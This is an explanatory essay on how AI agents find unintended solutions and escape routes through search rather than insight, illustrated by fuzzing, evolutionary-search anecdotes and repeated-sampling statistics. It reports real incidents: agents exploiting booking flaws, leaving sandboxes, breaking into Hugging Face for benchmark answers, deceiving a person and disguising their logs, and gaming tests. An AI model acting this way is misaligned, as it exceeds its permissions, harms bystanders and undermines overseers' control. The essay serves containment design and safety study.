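# Brute-Force Search and Insight in AI Agents: Why Unexpected Escape Routes Are Found

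## The argument and the terms it uses

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions to reach a goal and observes the results. Most agents in use today are language models, the kind of program behind a chatbot, connected to tools such as a web browser or a command line, which let them act over many steps on their own. These agents sometimes reach their goals in ways that nobody planned. Axios, in *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), reported that an Australian man asked his AI assistant to book a sold-out fitness class. The assistant found a flaw in the booking system and used it to book him into classes months beyond the normal limit. When he then asked it to move him up a waiting list, it used another flaw to remove a stranger from the list.

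An agent that finds an unexpected escape route may have had an insight, meaning that it saw the problem in a new way that showed why the solution would work, or it may have searched. In brute-force search, the simplest form, a system tries and checks candidates one after another without knowing which are promising. In guided search, it uses knowledge or feedback to choose what to try next. The difference between insight and search matters to anyone who builds limits around an agent. If getting past a limit takes insight, the main concern is how clever the agent is, but if search is enough, a fairly dull agent can do it with plenty of tries and tools.

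### An agent, a file and fifty endpoints

Suppose an office gives an agent one instruction, to fetch last year's budget report and save it in a shared folder. This is the agent's goal, meaning the outcome that someone asks it to bring about. The designers expect the agent to request the report from the file server, but the server rejects the request.

The agent can also send requests to fifty endpoints, which are addresses or functions of computer services. One returns the weather, another books a meeting room, and another converts documents between formats. The agent tries them all, and forty-nine return an error or something useless. The last, a document preview service, has its own permission to read from the file server and returns the full text of the report.

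A route is a sequence of actions that reaches the goal or earns a reward. The intended route went through the file server, but there was another through the preview service, which nobody had planned. One team let the preview service read files because it could not make previews otherwise. A second team let the agent use the preview service because that seemed harmless. No one looked at the two decisions together.

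All of this happened inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits the files, networks and tools an agent can reach. One definition in *Sandbox*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, describes an environment that keeps software away from all system resources "except those for which the software is authorized". By that definition the office's sandbox worked, because the agent used only the fifty endpoints the designers had authorised. An older definition in the same entry is stricter and allows only an essential set of permissions. Nobody at the office had asked whether the agent needed all fifty endpoints to fetch one file.

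### Unintended solutions and escape routes

Whether the agent did anything wrong depends on why the file server refused. If a password had expired overnight, the office may be delighted to have its report. If someone had decided that the agent should not see the budget, the agent has gained access it was not meant to have. The agent makes the same requests and gets the same result in both cases.

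An unintended solution is a route that satisfies the stated goal or score but is not what the designers wanted. An escape route is an unintended solution that also crosses a boundary the agent was meant to stay within. Many unintended solutions are bad behaviour but cross no such boundary. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight test settings for what they call specification gaming, an action that scores highly but that developers or users did not intend. In one setting, a model handles customer service and must share a link where customers rate it. Gaming here means leaving the link out more often with an angry customer than with a friendly one. In another, the model must summarise a set of articles, one of which is an empty file, and gaming means making up a summary of that file in the right format.

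Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has seen both kinds. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* mentions models that left a sandbox to complete a task, which is an escape route. It also mentions models that looked up the answers to a coding test in the project's history of earlier versions. This is an unintended solution, and it becomes an escape route only if someone had put that history off limits.

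The boundary can also be a limit on the exercise rather than the wall of a sandbox. In the summer of 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that agents in a cybersecurity exercise had taken unsanctioned actions on the open Internet, some of them aimed at real people. Scientific American pointed out in *AI agents went rogue again* that the agents had not broken out of anything, because the institute had deliberately enabled Internet access. They still crossed the limits of the exercise, so their routes count as escape routes. Such a boundary exists only if someone has specified it, so *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), a review of such incidents, emphasizes whether the objective and the environment specify what is off limits.

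### The four premises

The argument that search alone can turn up such routes has four premises.

1. The environment holds routes that its designers did not list.
2. The agent makes many varied attempts.
3. Some signal shows which attempts worked.
4. None of this requires understanding why a route works.

Unlisted routes are plausible because there are so many possible sequences of requests. Even if each of the fifty endpoints accepts only one kind of request, there are 50 single requests, 2,500 sequences of two and 125,000 sequences of three. A careful designer might check the single requests by hand but will not check all the sequences of three. Almost all of these sequences do nothing useful, but the premise is true if even one of them delivers the report and is missing from the designers' list.

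The attempts have to be varied as well as many, since an agent that keeps sending the same request to the file server will keep being refused, even after ten thousand tries. In practice, agents often start varying their attempts because they have been blocked. *The Troy Moment* (2026), a study of how language-model agents handle impossible tasks, treats persistence as a central precursor of rule-breaking, because an agent that keeps going after the legitimate route has run out is in effect already searching for a loophole. Axios found the same pattern across dozens of reported breaches, in which people set the objective and the agents improvised the means, looking for another way through when they met a barrier.

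In the office, the signal is the arrival of the file. It is easy to check and hard to mistake, but it doesn't show how the file got there, because a report from the preview service looks exactly like one from the file server. Agents receive such signals all the time, unlike a model that only answers questions. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) traces the discovery of forbidden shortcuts to this combination of long action sequences and feedback from the real world.

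A program that tried the fifty endpoints in alphabetical order would also have got the report, without knowing that the preview service had its own access or what a preview is. An agent that did understand might have tried the preview service first and needed fewer attempts. So the premise is that understanding is unnecessary, and it leaves open how much a given agent has.

### Goals in instructions, rewards in training

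A reward is a number that scores behaviour and, in training, makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The office agent has a goal but receives no reward. It is at work, not in training, so the file's arrival doesn't change it. Calling that arrival a reward causes a good deal of confusion. If the developers had earlier trained the agent on ten thousand such errands, scoring 1 whenever the file reached the folder and 0 otherwise, that score would have been a reward. A detour through a preview service would have earned the same 1 as the intended route, so the training would have made such detours more likely.

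Even then, it does not follow that the trained agent is trying to get the number. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued against that inference in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without the finished task to the finished task without reward. An agent trained to eat pizza, for example, would have to choose the reward over the pizza. An agent can collect a lot of reward in training and still fail that test.

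Training can also leave habits that serve neither the goal nor any reward, so an agent's instructions don't fully predict what it will try. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) placed an agent in small game-like environments. When a locked door blocked the path, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time, but keys also influenced its behaviour when they had no use. The paper suggests that the model may have learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games, and that its instructions did not fully override this association.

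Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in how the score is computed. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that some writers use the term only for training, while others apply it to any exploited evaluation, including one that a trained model encounters in deployment. The wider use is common, but it makes it easy to forget that the score changes the agent only during training.

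### No wish to escape

The four premises do not include a desire to escape. The office agent encounters the boundary as one more failed request in its task, and it has no desire for freedom and no hostility toward the file server.

Several experts interpreted the best-known incident of 2026 in much this way. An agent that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark left its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets, to get the benchmark's hidden answers. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American for *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety organisation Apollo Research, accepted the word "rogue" for behaviour so far from what OpenAI intended, and added that hacking another company was plainly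 not an acceptable way to do the task. But he too distinguished this from a model developing malicious goals of its own. The two differ over whether the agent did as it was told, but neither attributes the incident to a desire to escape.

An agent may not notice that there is a boundary. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* recounts a separate report from Anthropic, in which models treated real systems as part of the exercise because they falsely believed their environment was offline, as they had been told.

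The four premises do not assume that an agent wants to escape, but they do not rule it out. An agent that did want to escape would satisfy all four, and would presumably try harder. Some recorded behaviour also seems to involve more than trying many possible routes. Scientific American reported that in the UK tests, one agent tried to deceive a real person, edited its earlier activity to appear harmless when challenged, and considered coming back under a new identity. The premises do not predict this behaviour, so explaining it will require something more.

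### A prediction and a rule for design

People draw two conclusions from the premises, often together. The first is a prediction that such an agent will tend to find routes its designers did not foresee. The second is a design rule that containment (limiting what an agent can do, whatever it tries to do) should not depend on foreseeing those routes.

Practitioners hold a version of this view. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at "finding unexpected paths to a goal", often getting past restrictions that nobody had thought to write down. However, Anthropic attributes this to capability, while the argument's premises include only attempts and a signal. A more capable model might find more routes because it understands more or because it can keep trying for longer without losing track of what it is doing, and Anthropic's remark is consistent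 with both explanations.

The prediction follows from the premises only if the unlisted route is within reach of the attempts. If the only way to the budget report were one sequence of twelve requests, there would be about 2.4 × 10^20 sequences to try, and a blind search through all of them at a thousand a second would take more than seven billion years. So the routes must be short or plentiful, or something must guide the search.

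The agent must also keep trying, rather than report that the file server refused and stop, and it must then use what it finds. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues have useful evidence on this. Every frontier model they tested gamed its task at least some of the time in most of the eight settings. Grok 4 had the highest rate, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest. (All three date from 2025, and newer models may rank differently.) One setting was a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. Giving models a permitted way to give up on a task like this lowered the rate substantially, though not to zero, and so did telling them not to exploit the flaw. The researchers deliberately made many of the exploits easy to carry out, so their results are much better evidence of models' willingness to take a shortcut than of their ability to find a hidden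 one.

Individual incidents cannot show how strongly to read "tend to" in the prediction. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* warns that the OpenAI and Anthropic accounts establish neither how often such behaviour occurs nor a common mechanism behind it. Scientific American reports that in the UK tests, 10 of 122 runs with seven models, or about 8%, contained actions outside the intended scope. Of the 19 such actions, 17 came from a single model, Anthropic's Mythos 5. The institute had also switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, and some of its prompts were misconfigured, so the 8% figure is not an estimate for ordinary use. The prediction is best read as a claim that unforeseen routes turn up more often as attempts and reachable endpoints multiply, not that most agents will find one on most days.

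The rule for design needs support beyond the prediction, because designers could respond to the prediction by trying to foresee more routes. This would work for fifty endpoints, since someone could test them all in an afternoon and would find the preview service. It works less well as sequences get longer and as services change after the test, and the rule depends on this difficulty being great enough that some routes will always be missed. The rule also depends on the stakes, since the office could tolerate a surprise if the file were only the canteen menu.

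Finally, containment cannot rely on foresight alone. Anthropic distinguishes supervising what an agent does from limiting what it can do, and observes that any defence that works only with some probability will miss some cases. The usual tool for limiting is an allowlist, which permits only the listed actions or destinations and refuses everything else. If the office had allowed only the file server, nobody would have needed to know what the other fifty endpoints could do. Some foresight is still necessary, because someone has to know how the one permitted service will respond to requests.

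The two conclusions rest on different premises, so either can hold without the other. An office with trivial files might accept the prediction and reasonably ignore the rule. The rule could be sound even if agents never searched for anything, because a hard limit also stops careless users and outside attackers. In Anthropic's example, credentials that never enter the sandbox cannot leak from it, no matter who or what looks for them.

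## Search that finds solutions without understanding them

A program that tries fifty endpoints in alphabetical order needs no understanding, but fifty is a small number. The fourth premise would hardly matter if search without understanding worked only on lists a person could read in an afternoon. How many more candidates such a search can handle depends on how it chooses the next one and how much information it gets from each failure.

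### Kinds of search and the knowledge they use

Suppose a machine has 20 buttons and opens when someone presses the right sequence of ten, with repeats allowed. Exhaustive enumeration tries the sequences in a fixed order. It needs only a way to list the candidates and a test that recognises success, and it will find a solution if one exists and there is time to finish. Random generate-and-test picks each sequence at random and applies the same test. It doesn't need the list, but it sometimes repeats sequences, so when only one sequence is right it needs about twice as many tries on average. Both are brute-force search, because a failure gives no hint about where to look next.

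Evolutionary search uses failed candidates to find better ones. It starts with a batch of random candidates, scores them all, copies the better ones with small random changes, and then scores the copies, repeating for as many rounds as computing time allows. The scoring rule, called a fitness function, must give higher scores to more promising wrong answers, not just test for success. Evolutionary search counts as guided search because the scores determine what it tries next, but they are its only guide, and no part of the procedure represents why a candidate scored well.

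Guided search can also use knowledge of the problem itself, and even a little can greatly reduce the number of possibilities to check. The eight queens puzzle asks for a way to place eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. If each queen can go on any of the 64 squares, there are about 281 trillion placements. Recognizing that the queens are identical and cannot share a square reduces this to about 4.4 billion. Recognizing that two queens in the same row or column always attack each other reduces it further to 40,320, which a computer can check in an instant. Each reduction comes from understanding something about the puzzle, so anyone who thinks search can do without understanding has to explain how it would handle the larger numbers.

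### Combinatorial explosion and partial feedback

The button machine has no such shortcuts. With 20 possible actions at each of ten steps, there are 20^10 sequences, or about 10 trillion, and only one opens the machine. A program that tried a thousand a second would need about 325 years to try them all. Each further step multiplies the total by 20, so a computer twenty times as fast could handle only one more step in the same time. Computer scientists call this growth combinatorial explosion, and it is the best reason to doubt that search without understanding can find anything interesting.

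Now suppose that the machine clicks whenever a press is correct. The searcher needs at most 20 tries to find each button in the sequence, and at most 200 in all, because the choices at each step now add up instead of multiplying. The searcher still has no idea why the sequence opens the machine. Partial feedback like these clicks helps a great deal, even when it is sparse.

| When the machine clicks | Most tries needed | Time at a thousand tries a second |
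|---|---|---|
| After every correct step | 200 | 0.2 seconds |
| After every two correct steps | 2,000 | 2 seconds |
| After every five correct steps | 6.4 million | under 2 hours |
| Only when it opens | about 10 trillion | about 325 years |

The searcher also has to be able to build on the clicks. If a wrong press resets the machine, the searcher must repeat the buttons already found, which is tedious but still takes at most 1,100 presses for the 200 tries. If a wrong press locks the machine permanently, the first mistake ends the search. If some wrong buttons also click, the searcher can follow them into a dead end.

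The objection holds when there is no partial feedback. A well-made password check rejects a guess with one wrong character in the same way as complete nonsense, so a near miss doesn't help. Many ordinary computer services reveal more. If a file service answers one request with "no such folder" and the next with "wrong date format", it has given partial feedback, because the second request evidently got further.

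### A text file that became an image

Fuzzing tests a program with huge numbers of mutated inputs to look for bugs. Michal Zalewski's *Pulling JPEGs out of thin air* (2014) describes an experiment with afl-fuzz, a fuzzer he wrote. He gave it a text file containing only the word "hello" and used it to test a program that reads JPEG images. The program immediately rejected the file. Zalewski remarks that such a run would normally be pointless, because dozens of random changes are astronomically unlikely to combine into a valid image.

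But afl-fuzz also records which parts of the program's code each input triggers. Within about a millisecond, it had changed the first byte of the file to the value that begins every JPEG. The program still rejected the file, but slightly different code had run, so afl-fuzz kept the altered file and continued mutating it. Soon a change to the second byte completed a JPEG's opening marker, and the program reported that the image had ended too early. Each byte has 256 possible values, so guessing both together could take 65,536 tries, while finding them one at a time takes at most 512.

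The fuzzer built up more of the format in the same way, over several hundred rounds of mutation and several hundred million runs of the program. After about six hours on an eight-core computer, it had produced a valid image, a blank greyscale strip 3 pixels wide and 784 tall. Starting from this image, it quickly produced many others that were more varied.

Zalewski had given afl-fuzz no information about images and had not tuned it for this program. *Technical Details*, the documentation for its successor, AFL++, describes the same basic procedure. The tool adds any mutated input that produces a new transition inside the program to its queue of starting points, without automatically replacing the older ones, so it can explore several incompatible features of a format side by side. Gutmann (2016) ran the original tool on his own code for handling cryptographic keys. He started it with a key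 file in one format and was surprised to find himself stepping through the code for a completely different one. The tool had mutated his file into a valid but meaningless example of the second format.

The knowledge about JPEGs in Zalewski's experiment was in the program under test. Its programmers had written code for each part of the format, so each part that the fuzzer got right made new code run. They wrote that code to read images, not to help a fuzzer make them. Similarly, nobody deliberately adds feedback to guide a search towards an unintended solution, so any partial feedback on the way there has to be a by-product of how people built the system. The JPEG experiment is good evidence that such by-products can lead a search a very long way.

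The fuzzer example is weaker evidence about agents, because the fuzzer could observe the code running inside the program. According to Zalewski, the first correct byte made no difference to the output visible from outside. The fuzzer also made roughly ten thousand attempts a second, far more than an agent can usually send to a remote service.

Even with these advantages, afl-fuzz could get stuck. Zalewski, who calls it "still a brute-force tool" at its core, gives the example of a program that compares a 14-character password all at once and stops if anything is wrong. With 95 printable characters, there are about 5 × 10^27 possible passwords. If the program checked one character at a time and each correct character ran new code, 1,330 tries would be enough. Because of such checks, he expected less luck with PNG images. He thought a fuzzer would need a far deeper understanding of the target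 program to handle them consistently, so understanding helps a search most where there is no feedback to guide it.

### Surprises in digital evolution

The fuzzer was at least doing the job its author had built it for. Evolutionary search has a long record of satisfying a fitness function in ways that its users did not want. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, asked researchers for first-hand accounts and chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions. They sorted these into four categories:

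- misspecified fitness functions, where the score rewarded something other than what the researchers had in mind
- unintended debugging, where the search exploited a bug that nobody knew about
- legitimate solutions that exceeded the researchers' expectations
- convergence with biology, where the solutions resembled ones found in nature

GenProg is a system that repairs faulty programs. It evolves changes to the code and scores each version by the number of tests it passes. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort, using tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has no numbers out of order.

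In another GenProg experiment, the fitness function compared each candidate's output with the correct output, which the researchers kept in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores, although they were clearly still broken. One candidate had deleted the text files, and with nothing left to compare, the scoring code gave full marks to it and all the others. In a third project, the researchers limited how much processor time a candidate could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which uses no processor time.

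The tic-tac-toe story comes from a graduate AI class that Risto Miikkulainen taught at the University of Texas at Austin in 1997. The students' programs played five-in-a-row against each other on an infinitely large board. Most entries used conventional methods of searching through moves, but one was a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, which evolutionary search had set. Its encoding of moves happened to allow squares extremely far away. Versions that played such a move at the start won many games, because the opposing programs expanded their record of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a forfeit.

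Charles Ofria's organisms were small programs that copied themselves and competed with one another. He was studying how they coped with high mutation rates, and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, ran the mutant in an isolated test environment, and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed constant for a while, then unexpectedly began to rise again. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, so any mutant that stopped copying when it received those inputs would pass the test and could then copy at full speed everywhere else.

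Ofria changed the test so that its inputs matched the normal ones, but copying rates still rose. Some organisms now randomly varied whether they performed the tasks that sped up their copying, and one that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of escaping detection. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

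Of these stories, Ofria's comes closest to an escape route, since his test was a barrier meant to keep faster copiers out. The programs also seemed to be trying to deceive an examiner, but they were far too simple to know they were being tested. Their behaviour can be explained entirely by the deletions, which removed the fast copiers that revealed their speed under test and left the others. So when a more capable system behaves differently under test, that alone does not prove that it intends to deceive, although it might.

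None of these searches had to overcome odds of 10 trillion to one. Returning an empty list and opening with a distant move are both short routes, and Lehman and colleagues observe that exploiting a loophole is often simpler than doing the task. Unintended solutions can also be more plentiful than intended ones. In one of their examples, Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved two-wheeled robots to drive toward a light and wanted to see whether evolution would find a well-known design that steers with small corrections. Many of the robots spun their way to the light instead. The researchers found that an extremely large share of the possible settings produced useful spinning, while the well-known design needed a delicate balance found in only a tiny part of the range. The calculation for the button machine is based on exactly one working route, so it overstates the difficulty when there are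 many.

### Thompson's circuit

All but the robots existed purely in software, where a patient person could in principle read every line. Adrian Thompson ran an evolutionary search on a physical chip. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes how he evolved a circuit to distinguish a 1 kHz signal from a 10 kHz one. He used 100 cells in one corner of a reconfigurable chip, with 1,800 bits of memory setting their functions and connections. Many people thought the experiment could not work. A clock to time the signals would have made the task trivial, but he provided none, and each cell responded within a few nanoseconds, while the signals had periods about 100,000 times as long.

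The search began with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. A computer loaded each string onto the chip, fed the resulting circuit five bursts of each signal in random order, and measured the output. The score was essentially the difference between the average output voltages for the two signals. The best circuit in the first batch put out a constant 5 volts whatever the input, and scored slightly above zero only because of noise. After 220 generations, the best circuit more or less copied its input to its output. By generation 2,800, it separated the two signals except for some rapid glitches, and by about generation 4,100, the rare remaining errors had disappeared.

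The experiment took two to three weeks, while Thompson worked on another project. There are 2^1,800 possible strings, a number with 542 digits, and the search tested about 250,000 of them.

The search seems to have succeeded because it received partial feedback. Thompson's earlier experiments, which checked only whether the output was above or below the threshold between a logical 0 and a logical 1, failed. He mentions this in passing, not as a controlled comparison, but it fits the arithmetic of the button machine. Until he calibrated the graded score, it gave a little credit to useless circuits that connected their output directly to their input, and the search got stuck on them. Thompson's understanding of the problem therefore entered the experiment through the score, but he did not specify how a solution should work.

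To find out how the finished circuit worked, Thompson held cells at constant values and watched for a change in the output. Only 32 of the 100 cells mattered. Some of those had no connected path to the output, yet holding one of them constant severely degraded the circuit's performance. Thompson suggested that such cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling. Engineers design circuits on such chips so that they can ignore these effects and treat each cell as a switch that is either on or off. The search was not restricted to designs of this kind, so the circuit it found could rely on any physical behaviour of the transistors.

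Later probing showed that the unconnected cells sat next to signal paths whose exact delays were important. But the core of the timing mechanism remained unexplained, so even the person who ran the search did not fully understand why its solution worked. This case is the strongest support here for the fourth premise.

The circuit was less fragile than retellings tend to suggest. Thompson reported that it worked perfectly across the 10-degree range that occurred during the search, whereas Lehman and colleagues write that it worked only in the specific temperature conditions of the lab. He made the chip hotter with a 60-watt light bulb and colder by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening, and in each case the output became unsteady for one of the two signals. When he moved the circuit to another part of the chip, its score fell by about 7%, and another 100 generations of search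 restored perfect performance. Without a full explanation of how the circuit worked, the main way to find its limits was to test it.

### What anecdotes can establish

Lehman and colleagues call their collection a "greatest hits". Researchers sent in stories about their own work, the organisers picked about a third of them, and nobody counted the experiments in which nothing odd happened. The 32 stories therefore cannot support the paper's claim that creative surprise is routine, or its suggestion that it may be universal in complex evolving systems. Lehman and colleagues leave it to future surveys to measure how often surprises occur. There is also some bias towards undercounting surprises, because researchers usually fix the fault, run the experiment again and publish only the final version.

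This hardly matters for the fourth premise, because one well-documented success without understanding is enough to establish it. But the collection is of little use for testing the prediction that agents tend to find unforeseen routes, because that is a claim about frequency. One of its few rates comes from an experiment by Richard Lenski and colleagues, in which digital organisms could evolve a complex logical function. About half of the populations evolved it, using anywhere from 17 to 43 instructions, and the rest never did. That rate is impressive for a process with no foresight. In several cases, the path to the function included mutations that reduced the organisms' fitness, two of them by half.

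Once someone has explained the empty list, hindsight also makes it hard to believe that nobody saw it coming. Lehman and colleagues ask readers to allow for this and to trust the experimenters' reports that they were surprised. That seems fair, but how surprised people are also depends on how hard they looked for such solutions beforehand.

### Not foreseen and not foreseeable

A designer who is surprised by a solution did not foresee it, but it may still have been foreseeable, meaning that a competent person making a reasonable effort could have predicted it before the search ran. This distinction affects the design rule, because more careful designers could deal with the foreseeable routes.

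Many of the outcomes in these stories were fairly foreseeable. A tester who asked what the laziest possible output would be might well have thought of an empty list, and a test that always uses the same inputs is open to exploitation. Lehman and colleagues recommend this kind of adversarial thinking. They add that experienced researchers develop better intuitions but still get surprised.

An evolutionary search that played the Atari game Q*bert found a sequence of moves after which the game stopped advancing to the next level and kept awarding points. This raised the best score on record from around 24,000 to nearly a million. The game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know of the bug even after decades of play. Nobody had found it by studying the code, though someone who studied it closely presumably could have.

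Thompson's circuit was far less foreseeable. Designing it on paper would have required equations for every piece of metal and silicon involved, which Thompson considers impractical. But he did anticipate the general kind of solution, and left out the usual design constraints so that the search could exploit the chip's physical behaviour. Designers can often foresee a kind of problem without foreseeing the specific case, and a limit on the whole kind will cover that case.

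Lehman and colleagues also appeal to a well-known result in theoretical computer science, that for many programs nobody can predict the outcome without running them. This result rules out a general method that works for every program, but people can still predict what particular programs will do, so it does not make any particular loophole unforeseeable.

The cases are stronger evidence of how much effort foresight takes. Ofria's first repair failed and he had to find another. William Punch and a group of physicists were looking for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and their search placed all the atoms at the same point in space, which the physicists' model did not rule out. The physicists patched the model, the search produced another result that broke the laws of physics, and they ended the collaboration. Each flaw was easy to see once the search had exposed it, but nobody could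 tell how many were left, and knowing that the rest are foreseeable in principle is little help to a designer in that position.

### Competence without comprehension

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the phrase "competence without comprehension" for abilities that do not depend on understanding. In *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"* (2009), he starts with MacKenzie, a hostile critic of Darwin who complained in 1868 that, on Darwin's theory, a flawless machine could come from a maker with no idea how to build one. MacKenzie thought this was absurd, but Dennett accepts it as true. Dennett pairs it with the work of Alan Turing. Before Turing, computers were people who did calculations for a living, many with degrees in mathematics. Turing showed that a machine could do their arithmetic perfectly without knowing what arithmetic is.

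One of Dennett's examples from nature is the cuckoo chick, which pushes its host's eggs out of the nest. The chick gets more food as a result, but it does not need to know that this is the reason for its behaviour. Dennett calls such a reason a free-floating rationale, meaning that it explains why a behaviour or design works although neither the animal nor natural selection represents it. Ofria's organisms similarly had an excellent reason to stop copying under test, but only Ofria was ever aware of it.

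Dennett does not draw a sharp line between competence and comprehension. He writes that as a competence grows, it becomes less persuasive to insist that it contains no comprehension, and he regards computing devices as having partial comprehension. His idea therefore supports the fourth premise as a claim about what search requires, but it does not imply that a capable agent understands nothing.

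Clatterbuck (2018), in *Dennett's Canon and Major Cognitive Transitions*, raises an objection about trials that take place in the mind. Dennett's later work distinguishes creatures that learn by trial and error in the world from creatures that can first test an action in an internal model. Dennett holds that the second kind need not comprehend their models. Clatterbuck asks what, in that case, selects among the model's outputs. Real consequences separate good actions from bad ones, but a merely imagined action has none, and Dennett's account includes no inner judge who understands the options.

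One could reply that the selection can be mechanical. A chess program can look ahead through thousands of positions and choose among them with a scoring formula, without understanding the formula. Natural selection might have given animals something similar by eliminating those whose inner scores led to bad choices. But anyone who makes this reply concedes part of Clatterbuck's point, because the formula is a substitute for the real outcome and has to come from somewhere, perhaps from a programmer who understood chess or from a long history of real trials.

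Zalewski's fuzzer avoided the difficulty by testing each candidate on a running program, and Thompson's search did so by testing each one on a physical chip. An agent that sends requests to endpoints and sees the replies can test its candidates in the same way. If it instead works out a whole route before sending anything, it has no feedback, and it is much harder to argue that it could find an obscure route without any understanding.

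## The number of attempts and the chance of success

An agent that tests its candidates by sending real requests can be wrong almost every time and still succeed if it tries often enough. The second premise therefore requires many varied attempts. The number needed depends mainly on the chance that a single attempt works.

### The formula for repeated attempts

Suppose that every attempt has the same chance p of succeeding and that no attempt affects another. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, two attempts both fail with probability (1 − p)^2, and n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

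If p is 1 in 10,000, the formula gives these results:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | about 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 50,000 | over 99% |

Up to about a thousand attempts, making ten times as many attempts raises the chance of at least one success almost tenfold. After that the chance grows more slowly, because more of the extra attempts come after the first success. Ten thousand attempts produce one success on average, but some batches of 10,000 contain two or three successes and 37% contain none.

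An attempt can be a single request or a run (one complete session of an agent on a task), as long as p refers to the same unit. An office that ran its agent 40 times a day would reach 10,000 runs in 250 days. A developer with a thousand such customers would reach that number in six hours. If 1 run in 10,000 ended in an escape, about half of the customers would go nearly six months without seeing one, while the developer would see about four a day.

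### Where the formula breaks down

The formula does not hold when attempts depend on one another. Suppose the office agent has only ten ideas for getting the budget report and keeps repeating them. If each service always gives the same answer to the same request, 10,000 attempts are no more likely to succeed than ten, and the chance of success is 0.1% instead of 63%.

Dependence between attempts can also help the agent. If exactly one of 10,000 possible requests works, and the agent never repeats a failed one, it is certain to succeed by the time it has tried them all. If failures give partial feedback, like the clicks of the button machine, p rises during the search and the formula can give far too low an estimate of the chance of success.

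The value of p can also differ between tasks. Suppose that 1 task in 100 has a loophole that each attempt finds 1% of the time, and the other 99 have none. The average p is again 1 in 10,000. After 10,000 attempts at every task, the agent will have found practically every loophole, but it will have succeeded on only 1% of tasks, compared with the 63% the formula gives. Another 40,000 attempts at each task would add nothing. For any given average p, uneven chances always lower the overall success rate below the formula's figure, because more of the attempts are repeat successes on easy tasks, which don't raise the rate.

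In the 99 tasks without a loophole, p is zero, so no number of attempts will find one. Designers hope for this case, but from the outside they can't tell it from one in which p is very small.

### Repeated sampling from language models

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, tested how much repeated attempts alone could improve a language model's success rate. They gave models up to 10,000 independent attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was correct. The models were modest even for 2024, but the results are a good check on the formula. The third column below shows the formula's predictions if every problem had the same p.

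| Model and task | One attempt | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, real software faults, 250 attempts | 15.9% | over 99% | 56% |
| Gemma-2B, contest programming, 10,000 attempts | 0.02% | about 86% | 7.1% |
| Pythia-160M, mathematics, 10,000 attempts | 0.27% | over 99% | 57% |

Repetition helped a great deal, but the results fell well short of the formula's predictions each time. Repeated attempts solved 56% of the software faults, while the best single-attempt system of the day solved 43%. Five attempts by the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the faults and cost less than a third as much as one attempt by either GPT-4o, which solved 24.0%, or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved 26.7%. This supports the idea that a fairly weak agent can make up for its limits with extra attempts.

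The one complete failure involved eight models from the Pythia family, which solved none of the contest programming problems in 10,000 attempts at each. Brown and colleagues suspect that these models had seen too little code in training. A model that gives every possible text some probability would eventually write a correct program, but p was too small for 10,000 attempts to produce one. A route can therefore exist that a particular agent has almost no chance of finding.

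The study also shows that repeated attempts depend heavily on the third premise, a signal that shows which ones worked. On a set of mathematics problems, the share for which Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. But when a majority vote or a scoring model had to pick one answer from all the attempts, the largest improvement over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%. The extra 9,900 attempts helped very little without a reliable check, which an agent looking for a file has.

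### Why a spread of chances gives a power law

Brown and colleagues found that success across a whole set of problems often rose along a smooth, slow curve. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) noted in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that this was puzzling. If each attempt at a single problem succeeds with probability p, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls exponentially, so each extra batch of the same size cuts it by the same factor. Across all the problems, the shortfall from complete success instead followed a power law, so each further cut by the same factor required multiplying the number of attempts rather than adding a fixed number.

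The spread of p explains this. If every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally common in a set of problems, the average of (1 − p)^n is 1/(n + 1), so the failure rate is 10% after 9 attempts, 1% after 99 and 0.1% after 999. If every problem instead had p = 0.5, the mixed set's average, ten attempts would bring the failure rate below 0.1%. In the mixed set, early attempts solve the easy problems, and the remaining failures come from problems with p close to zero.

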